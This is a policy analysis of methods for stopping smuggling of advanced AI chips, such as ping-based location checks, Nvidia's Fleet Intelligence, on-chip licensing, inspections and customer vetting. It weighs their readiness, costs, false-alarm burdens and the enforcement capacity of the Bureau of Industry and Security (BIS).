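Audits can help if the auditor doesn't depend on the people who made the sale. An auditor can choose customers at random, trace the payments, and call the customer's supposed office without going through the sales team. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit outside auditors, although no such system exists yet. Avellar also recommends software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies, but for screening buyers before a sale, not monitoring them afterwards.

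Penalties give managers a reason to want the audits to succeed. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million, and it expected three years of probation. But the case ended in 2025, ten years after the sales began, and a manager may not worry much about a fine that could come a decade later.

The chance of getting caught matters too. Suppose a provider can make $20 million from a prohibited customer and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. The fine would have to be more than $80 million for cheating to lose money on average. Large providers can pay such a fine and have licenses and reputations to lose. A shell company can't pay and has no license or reputation to protect, so penalties work mainly by making the companies that deal with it more careful.

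### Would tracking make the chips less secure?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that hackers could exploit a feature meant to catch smugglers. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that American and allied customers would receive the same chips. A hacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature might learn the location of chips in military systems, or even disrupt those systems. Older chips could keep the flaw long after the manufacturer had fixed it in new ones. Like Reber, O'Grady cites the Clipper Chip as a warning, and notes that only one commercial phone ever used it.

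Tech Policy Press raises similar concerns about location beacons, GPS receivers and features that "call home". A ping-based check doesn't need a location beacon or GPS receiver, but the server does have to contact a landmark.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, replies that the check can use existing features. Some GPUs can already sign attestations, and data centers already collect each chip's temperature and power use. Software could add a rough location to this data without reading the customer's programs or being able to slow the chip. The companies would keep the data and notify the government only when they had evidence of diversion or tampering. The July 2025 draft does not require kill switches, but the Fund overstates this by saying that the Act forbids them.

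Nvidia's product supports much of this reply. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional program with public source code that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. The program is less optional now that Nvidia is requiring neoclouds outside the US to use it, but the company evidently thinks it can check for smuggling without making customers' systems unacceptably vulnerable.

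NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* instructions require administrator rights to install the program, so a hacker who slipped malicious code into an update could do serious damage to a server. Much of the software that data centers already use carries the same risk. A central list of chip locations would also attract spies, though they would learn less from a list accurate only to about 50 miles than from one with street addresses. Military sites could use inspections instead and stay off the network.

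The cybersecurity objection is much stronger against licensing than against location checks, because a license system is meant to be able to stop chips from running. The more serious problem for location checks is that the keys already in the chips were not designed to withstand attacks by the owner. Using those keys avoids new hardware, but it makes replies easier to fake than they would be with a purpose-built, tamper-resistant part.

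### Catching most smugglers, or stopping a state

A check can be useful even if it can be beaten. Avellar considers a check worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, and smugglers will give up on shipments that are no longer profitable. Brass and Aarne think location checks combined with a chip registry would make large-scale faking impractical for almost everyone except states.

A determined state could also run its own laboratories, supply a front company with real passports, and pressure employees of a chipmaker or cloud provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes supply chain sabotage as the most serious threat from states, because a hidden weakness added during design or manufacturing could affect every chip in a production run.

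A state may not need to deceive a location check. If smuggled chips reach a data center that its government protects, the operators can leave the check unanswered, and American inspectors cannot visit the site to investigate.

Licensing would at least force the state to break the locks. If ten laboratories could each unlock one chip a day, they would need 100 days for 1,000 chips and 27 years for 100,000. A frontier developer needs closer to 100,000 chips, while a military program could do a great deal with 1,000. So unless the state found a flaw that unlocked every chip at once, licensing would do more to limit China's total computing power than to keep advanced chips out of a weapons laboratory.

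## How soon could each method be working?

Exporters and cloud companies already check at least some of their customers. The hardware methods range from an Nvidia program that monitors more than 100,000 GPUs to locks that exist only in research papers. The table uses four stages. An *idea* exists only on paper, a *prototype* has worked in a test, a method in *limited use* covers some real chips or customers, and a method in *wide use* is routine across the industry.

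| Method | Stage in December 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a buyer's name on government lists | Wide use | Better data on who owns the buyer |
| Tracing who owns the customers that rent chips | Limited use | Trained staff, and someone to check their work |
| On-site inspections | Limited use | More inspectors and reliable lists of chips |
| Attestation through Fleet Intelligence | Limited use | Enrollment of most chips |
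| Ping-based location checks | Prototype, perhaps limited use | Landmarks, and tests against owners who cheat |
| Fingerprinting a GPU | Prototype | Much faster measurements, and tests on more chips |
| Random requests to return a chip | Idea | A registry of chips and places to receive them |
| Adding up a customer's use across providers | Idea | A way for providers to share records |
| On-chip licensing through firmware | Idea | A chipmaker willing to build it |
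| Embedded off-switches and FlexHEG | Idea | New hardware |

Avellar rates both ping-based checks and return requests as "novel" because export enforcement doesn't use either yet. But ping-based checks are further along, since researchers have tried them on real machines.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced the software that became Fleet Intelligence. It presented the software as a maintenance tool that data-center operators could install to find overheating chips, failing parts and wasted electricity. In the announcement, Nvidia called it optional and didn't mention smuggling. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tried it early, and Nvidia released it to everyone for free in May 2026.

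The owner installs a small program (an agent) on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent collects data on the GPUs' power use, temperature, how busy they are, the condition of the links between them, errors, and driver and firmware versions. It sends this data to an Nvidia cloud service, where the owner can see it on a dashboard. The agent can't change any settings. On chips that support attestation, the service also checks every day, or on demand, that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

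Those measurements don't include location. TechSpot reported that the dashboard shows where GPUs physically are, but it does so at least partly by grouping servers into "compute zones". Nvidia describes a zone as a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. If a zone is just a label that the owner chooses, a server in Shenzhen could appear under "Singapore".

Timing the replies would help prevent this. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. Avellar adds that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks based on delays to its own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's technical description of the May release mentions neither landmarks nor timing, so it isn't clear how much of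 the location data a government auditor sees would come from measurements and how much from the owner.

On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that Megaspeed once held. The requirement gave new partners a reason to register, but it didn't obviously affect companies that could get chips without the status.

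On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to check that the chips were still there. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg called the overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

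Nvidia gave no start date and, as Voltgrid News points out, didn't say whether BIS would get any of the data outside an audit. The service runs its checks daily, so if 2,000 chips in Johor stopped reporting on a Monday, Nvidia could know by Tuesday. But BIS might not find out until its next audit, by which time the chips could be in China.

The tool still covers only a small share of Nvidia's chips. Companies that want new chips have a good reason to enroll. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He said that if promising to use the tool helped his company get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". Companies that already have all the chips they need have less reason to cooperate.

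### What researchers have demonstrated

Avellar reports that somebody has built a "rudimentary" ping-based check for Nvidia's H100, but doesn't describe how it worked or how accurate it was. This report is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but not that the check would catch a smuggler.

Researchers have published more detail about tests on other Nvidia chips, each covering a different part of the problem. In the B200 test described earlier, Alpay and Alpay timed replies from the host machine, not the GPU. They also built a tamper-evident record of each check, containing the landmarks, the reply times and a short code computed from each response. Changing any of these later would change the code for the whole record. An auditor could use such a record months later. Tee and Happel tested whether software could recognize individual H200s, but did not test whether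 it could locate them.

A more convincing demonstration would combine these parts. A GPU would sign a fresh challenge, several landmarks would time the signed reply, and a second team would move the GPU and try to hide the move. The researchers would then need to repeat the test on a few thousand chips in ordinary data centers to find out how often honest owners fail the check. All of this could be done with existing technology, but it would require help from a chipmaker and some data-center operators.

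### "Potentially infeasible" or "of course we can do this"

When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, Foster recalled that they responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster also has an interest in showing that the bill is practical.

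Nvidia's public actions are stronger evidence than Foster's memory. The company probably wouldn't require neoclouds around the world to verify their chips' locations if it thought this was infeasible. In his written testimony for the December 3 Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. This was a big change from the announcement a year earlier, which had described a tool for monitoring GPU health. Huang took no position on the Chip Security Act in the written testimony. Mollman reports that at the hearing, Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

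The trade group's statement may be partly right. The group represents many chip companies, and some of them may have nothing like Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has only shown that it can collect data from customers who cooperate, which is much easier than checking the location of a chip whose owner is trying to deceive it. Even if the trade group is right about pings, Commerce could require inspections instead.

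### Software, firmware and new chips

How long a hardware method takes depends mostly on what has to change.

**A software update** is the quickest method. Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence agent generally available about five months after first announcing it. The agent runs on the server's ordinary processor, and an administrator can install it in an afternoon with the same tools as other Linux software. The owner can also remove it just as quickly.

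**A firmware update** changes the code inside the chip or its supporting hardware, and only the manufacturer can sign the update. For ping-based checks, Avellar says manufacturers would have to give each chip a securely stored secret key and add a narrow connection through which the chip can answer a landmark's challenges. Some GPUs already have a suitable key. The manufacturer would need to test the update carefully, because a mistake could disable expensive chips. Data centers might have to take servers out of service to install it.

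Avellar thinks ping-based checks could be in place in about a year. That would fit the first deadline in the Chip Security Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates software-based checks as feasible in the near term. It cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that "several dozen" landmarks would be enough, and cloud companies could rent those out within days.

Licensing through firmware would probably take longer, even if existing chips have the right parts. Somebody would have to create an organization to issue the licenses, decide who gets them, and keep a failure there from stopping servers at hospitals or banks. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect.

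Updates also require someone to find the chips first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that adding a feature to existing chips depends on owners reporting them, or on spies and whistleblowers finding them. New chips avoid this problem because manufacturers can add the feature to every one at the factory.

**A new chip design** would take the longest. According to Petrie and colleagues, a basic location check doesn't need one, because the chip only has to prove its identity. New hardware could protect the chip's secret key better, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that versions with strong tamper resistance still need research and development.

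New hardware could also make the check more private. In one version that Petrie and colleagues describe, the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself and measures the distance between them. It then proves that it is in a permitted area without revealing even its rough location. This might reassure a bank or an allied military that didn't want Nvidia to know where its computers are.

### How long until half the world's computing power has a new feature?

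Once a new design is ready, the feature spreads quickly as customers buy the new chips, because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell more computing power in 2026 than all the designers it tracks had sold by the end of 2025. The world's total computing power is therefore at least doubling each year.

Suppose the total installed computing power keeps doubling every year, no old chips are retired, and every new chip has the feature from January 1, 2029. In the table, the computing power installed on that day equals 1.

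| Date | Total | Share with the feature | Share if only Nvidia adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| January 2030 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| January 2031 | 4 | 75% | 50% |
| January 2032 | 8 | 88% | 58% |

If Nvidia continues to supply two-thirds of new computing power, as assumed in the last column, the feature would take two years instead of one to reach half the total, and it could never cover more than two-thirds.

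In general, if the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, the share with the feature after *t* years is:

1 − 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If every new chip has the feature, chips with it will make up half of the world's computing power once the total has doubled. That takes about nine months at 2.5-fold growth a year, or about 20 months if growth slows to 50% a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that new chips will take more than a year to make up a large fraction of the total.

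The delay before 2029 matters more than the year after it. In this example, a designer who starts work in January 2027 and needs two years would ship the first chips in January 2029, when the world's computing power had already quadrupled and no existing chips had the feature. By January 2030, half of all computing power would have the feature, but the other half would still be four times the world's total in January 2027.

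Those older chips would also be the obvious ones to smuggle. They would be slower than new chips, but a buyer in China who couldn't get a new chip without a working location check or license might pay well for an old one. So a software or firmware method that works in 2027 is valuable even if a much better chip is coming in 2029.

### Inspections and return requests

Some location methods depend on buildings and staff more than on technology. Avellar suggests that owners who receive random return requests send the selected chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The staff there would need secure storage and training to recognize a fake chip or a swapped serial number. The US could start in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and could lend owners replacement chips.

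Data centers already replace broken chips, so removing a few more shouldn't be difficult. In a study that Avellar cites, operators replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs a year. Creating the registry from which BIS would choose the chips would take longer, because it would need information from foreign resellers as well as American exporters.

Suitable cameras for permanent video monitoring are hard to find. The tamper-resistant cameras that nuclear inspectors use aren't sold commercially. Avellar found one ordinary security camera that seems suitable, but couldn't confirm that it records its location and the time in the video.

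### Customer checks need people more than hardware

A cloud company can start checking its customers now. According to Avellar, software that screens customers and traces their owners is already on sale, although its results are only as reliable as the corporate data it uses.

Checking customers would still take considerable work. If a thorough check takes 20 hours and a neocloud has 200 customers, the checks would take 4,000 hours, or ten weeks for a team of ten. A neocloud that already had such a team when the remote-access rule took effect could finish within the 90 days that the rule gives existing providers to get licenses, but one that first had to hire and train a team might not.

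Rudometkin told Martin that some customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now have to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He didn't know yet whether this would slow his business down. Any delay should shrink somewhat on repeat orders, since a provider can keep a customer's file and update it.

BIS also has to be able to use the results. Avellar proposes an online platform, which BIS hasn't built, where companies would upload their customer checks. Software would compare the checks with export licenses and shipping records, and could flag a large buyer with no check on file. AI models could do much of the first reading. Cloud providers could also report twice a year how much computing each customer had used, from billing records they already keep.

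Reading the reports would be easier for BIS than investigating them. If 300 foreign providers each reported on 100 customers twice a year, BIS would get 60,000 reports. At 15 minutes each, about eight full-time employees could read them all. But if 2% of the reports led to investigations that took 40 hours each, BIS would need another 25 people, and many of the records and witnesses would be abroad.

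The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar thinks even this wouldn't fully close the agency's resource gap, and also says its technology is outdated. New investigators would still need access to foreign companies' records, which may require an agreement with the government of Malaysia or Singapore. BIS could get some access sooner by making it a condition of new export licenses, because a data center that wants more chips has to apply for a license.

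## What does each method cost, and who pays?

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-based system for checking chips' locations would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is less than the price of 40 H100s at $25,000 each, based on rebuilding.tech's valuation of 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million. Spread over the roughly 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025, $1 million comes to about 22 cents per chip.

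That pays for the measurements but not for investigating the chips that fail. The biggest costs may be sales that companies lose or delay, which don't appear in any agency's budget.

### CSET's 10 million scenarios

*Tracking AI Chips: What Does It Cost?*, a companion to CSET's 2026 report, compares ping-based checks with physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

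This is good evidence that pings are the better value, since the result didn't depend on one particular choice of numbers. But all 10 million scenarios come from the same model, so a mistake in how it represents smuggling could affect every one.

Detections per dollar also leaves out some things a government cares about:

- **Deterrence.** A smuggler who gives up because of the checks never becomes a detection.
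- **What happens next.** A ping might show that 500 chips are missing, while an inspector might also find shipping papers that lead to the smugglers.
- **Rented chips.** Neither method detects a prohibited customer who rents a chip that hasn't moved.
- **Lost sales.** A foreign buyer might object more to one method than to the other.

CSET therefore still wants inspectors to follow up on failed pings. Avellar describes inspections as labor-intensive and costly, and likewise suggests layering the methods.

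### How false alarms use up investigators' time

An invented example shows why pings can do so well, and why their error rate matters. All of these numbers are assumptions:

- One million exported chips are in 2,000 data centers, with 500 chips in each.
- The owners of 20 data centers (1%) have shipped their chips to China, and all 20 sites fail the location check.
- Of the 1,980 honest data centers, 5% also fail because of slow connections.
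- Each failure takes 80 hours to investigate, including a visit.

Investigators would have 119 cases, 99 of them involving honest data centers. The work would take 9,520 hours, or about a year's work for five people at 1,800 hours each, and 83% of that time would be spent on the honest data centers.

Random inspections would be much more wasteful. If the same five people visited 119 data centers at random, they could expect to find only one that had shipped its chips away, instead of 20 with the pings. Inspectors working from tips would do better than random inspectors, but about one in six of their visits would have to find missing chips to match the pings.

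The table changes only the error rate.

| Share of honest data centers that fail | Honest data centers investigated | Investigators needed for a year | Share of their time spent on honest data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 50% |
| 5% | 99 | 5 | 83% |
| 10% | 198 | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 990 | 45 | 98% |

The last row is plausible, since Brass and Aarne thought more than half of honest owners' chips might fail strict distance limits. In this example, following up on those failures would take more people than the 40 additional overseas officers BIS has requested.

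The cheapest remedy is usually to add another landmark. Suppose renting a server for it costs $1,200 a year and an investigator's time costs $100 an hour. An 80-hour investigation would cost $8,000 before flights and hotels, so a landmark that prevents one unnecessary investigation a year would save more than six times its cost. Many honest failures should also come from the same few places with poor connections, so one landmark could clear several data centers at once.

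Honest companies would bear part of the burden of each false alarm, because they would have to find the chips, repeat the test and perhaps report the failure to the government. Tech Policy Press objects that this burden would fall on law-abiding American companies, while smugglers would ignore the rules. The objection is fair about the paperwork, but smugglers' chips would also fail the test, and smugglers would have a harder time presenting them.

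### Who can afford to check customers?

The relative cost of a customer check depends on the size of the rental. If a thorough check takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000, as much as renting one H100 for 1,000 hours at $2 an hour.

| Rental | Price of the rental | Cost of the check, compared with that price |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s, for a day | $384 | More than five times as much |
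| 100 H100s for 30 days | $144,000 | 1.4% |
| 4,000 H100s for 90 days | $17.3 million | 0.01% |

The last row shows the order from the Kuala Lumpur start-up in the earlier example. A provider could easily afford to investigate that customer, but not a student who rents one server for a day. This is the economic case for Egan and Heim's threshold.

BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal had no minimum size, so it would have covered the student too. A provider could have used a much lighter check than this one, perhaps automatically comparing a name with a payment card. But having few customers wouldn't have made the required program and records much cheaper for a provider.

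BIS gave no cost estimate when it announced the November 2026 remote-access rule. The rule is probably cheaper for most small hosts than the 2024 proposal would have been, because a host with fewer than 758 H100s can't exceed the threshold by itself. The rule may be hardest on neoclouds that are big enough for it to matter but too small to have a compliance department. If a neocloud with $20 million in annual revenue spends $500,000 a year on compliance staff, lawyers and screening software, that is 2.5% of its revenue. A cloud company with $50 billion in annual revenue could spend 100 times as much, which would be only 0.1% of its revenue.

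The burden on a cloud company depends on its nationality as well as its size. An American-headquartered neocloud in Malaysia is exempt from the new country-based license requirement, while a Malaysian neocloud needs a license to get the same chips. Both have to investigate their customers, but the Malaysian company also bears the cost of waiting for the license.

Waiting can cost more than the investigation. If 1,000 H100s sit idle for 90 days because of a missing license, their owner loses about $4.3 million in rental income at $2 per chip-hour. That would pay for more than 2,000 of the thorough checks in this example.

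Companies also have to work out what the rules require, and the government is giving them less help. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) says the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that penalties are rising while government-led training and outreach have slowed. Large cloud companies can pay lawyers to tell them what "significant" computing power means, but a small provider that relied on free government advice may have to guess, or turn away every customer with a Chinese connection.

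### No price for on-chip licensing

No one appears to have published a full cost estimate for on-chip licensing, which is unsurprising because no chipmaker has built a system that export enforcers could use. rebuilding.tech lists offline licensing among possible chip mechanisms and warns that some of them may need years of research and development.

Petrie's embedded off-switches would use so few of a chip's transistors that the extra silicon should be cheap. Designing and testing the off-switches would cost more, and so would running an organization that had to issue licenses without interruption. The chip designer would pay for the engineering first, but could pass much of the cost on to customers while chips are scarce.

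The largest cost might come from mistakes. If a failure at the licensing organization stopped 10,000 H100s for a day, their owners would lose $480,000 in rent, at $2 per chip-hour. Two such days would cost nearly as much as IAPS's estimate for setting up and running location checks for several years. A bank or hospital that depended on the chips could lose much more than the rent. If a location-checking system failed for a day, it would only leave a gap in the data.

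### Delayed shipments and lost sales

The remote-access rule has already disrupted business. Nanos and colleagues report that Dell and Super Micro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and data-center operators that signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have until December 21, 2026 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

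SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled AI cloud business, which is more than 12,000 times IAPS's estimate for location checks, but the two figures measure different things. SemiAnalysis's figure is the value of contracts rather than lost profit, and a delayed contract may still go ahead. While chips are scarce, Nvidia may also sell the chips from a canceled order in Johor to a buyer in Texas or Denmark. Even if Nvidia sold every chip, the local developer, its bank and its construction workers would still lose business.

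The rule is meant to stop some of this business, such as a Chinese company renting 10,000 chips without a license, even though the data center loses the revenue. It should not make the data center lose its other customers, such as a Malaysian bank that can't get chips because its provider also served a Chinese company.

The Chip Security Act's effect on sales is more speculative. The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips, according to NBC's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says foreign competitors might gain. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that American allies might come to see Chinese technology as more private and reliable, even if American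 chips performed better. However, Chinese companies currently have few chips to sell to those allies.

Cost is the weakest part of the association's objection, at least for ping-based checks. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free, and the IAPS cost estimate is tiny compared with the price of the chips. Foreign buyers' distrust is a more serious concern, because they may dislike American monitoring even if it is free and works perfectly.

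How much a buyer has to reveal depends on the design. Semiconductor Engineering describes a method less intrusive than GPS tracking, in which systems regularly check whether their neighbors are still there. This shows that the systems are together without showing where they are. A smuggler could still avoid detection by moving the whole group, so an outsider would need some way to locate it.

### The companies that say tracking would raise sales

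In June 2026, six companies, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026) reports that they said the act would close important gaps in the export controls and make American chip companies more competitive.

GeoComply's chief executive, Kip Levin, told NBC News that location verification lets honest buyers prove they are following the rules, which would give policymakers "the confidence to approve larger deals and broader exports." A government that fears diversion might refuse to let a Malaysian company buy 50,000 chips, but agree if it could check daily that they were still in Malaysia.

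These companies sell such technology and would probably profit from the requirement. GeoComply already helps businesses such as Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC restrict their services to approved places, and its *Location verification for export controls* advertises that experience to companies affected by the bill. GeoComply also co-wrote a report that urged Congress to pass the Act. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification would probably be the main way to monitor chips, even though exporters could also use inspections. GeoComply would have much less to sell under a rule that relied on inspectors.

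The Semiconductor Industry Association also has a financial interest, because its members want to sell more chips with fewer conditions. So neither side's forecast is worth much without evidence, and so far there is little evidence about how buyers would respond.

Levin's argument also depends on the government giving something in return for verification. The rescinded January 2025 rule did this by counting delay-based checks toward a special authorization. But under BIS's November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company whose chips answer every ping still needs a license. BIS could count the pings in the company's favor when it reviews the application. Otherwise, the company pays for verification without getting any more chips.

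### BIS has more leads than investigators

All of these methods eventually create work for BIS staff, who must follow up on leads from failed pings, carry out inspections, and review the reports and license applications that customer checks produce. On-chip licensing would also require decisions about who may keep running their chips, although another agency could make them.

Even before anyone proposed sending BIS data from millions of chips, its analysts were identifying more suspicious companies than its staff could inspect, according to an older CSIS study, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. The study warned that better analysis would find still more shell companies and increase the need for agents. The agency's budget has grown since then, but so have its responsibilities. The remote-access rule alone adds license applications from five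 more countries and from data centers with Chinese customers.

DQIndia argues that policymakers should give BIS more money and staff instead of making companies track chips. More staff would help with every method. But in the example above, five people visiting data centers at random would find one of the 20 that had shipped chips away, and ten people would find about two. Five people could investigate all 20 if they had ping results to work from. With a 50% error rate, though, investigating every case in a year would take 45 people, and five would get through only about a ninth of them.

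BIS can shift some of the work to companies by requiring them to repeat failed tests, collect documents or hire auditors before it opens a case. This saves public money, but it raises costs for honest companies and lets dishonest ones choose a lenient auditor. BIS would still have to check some of the auditors' work.
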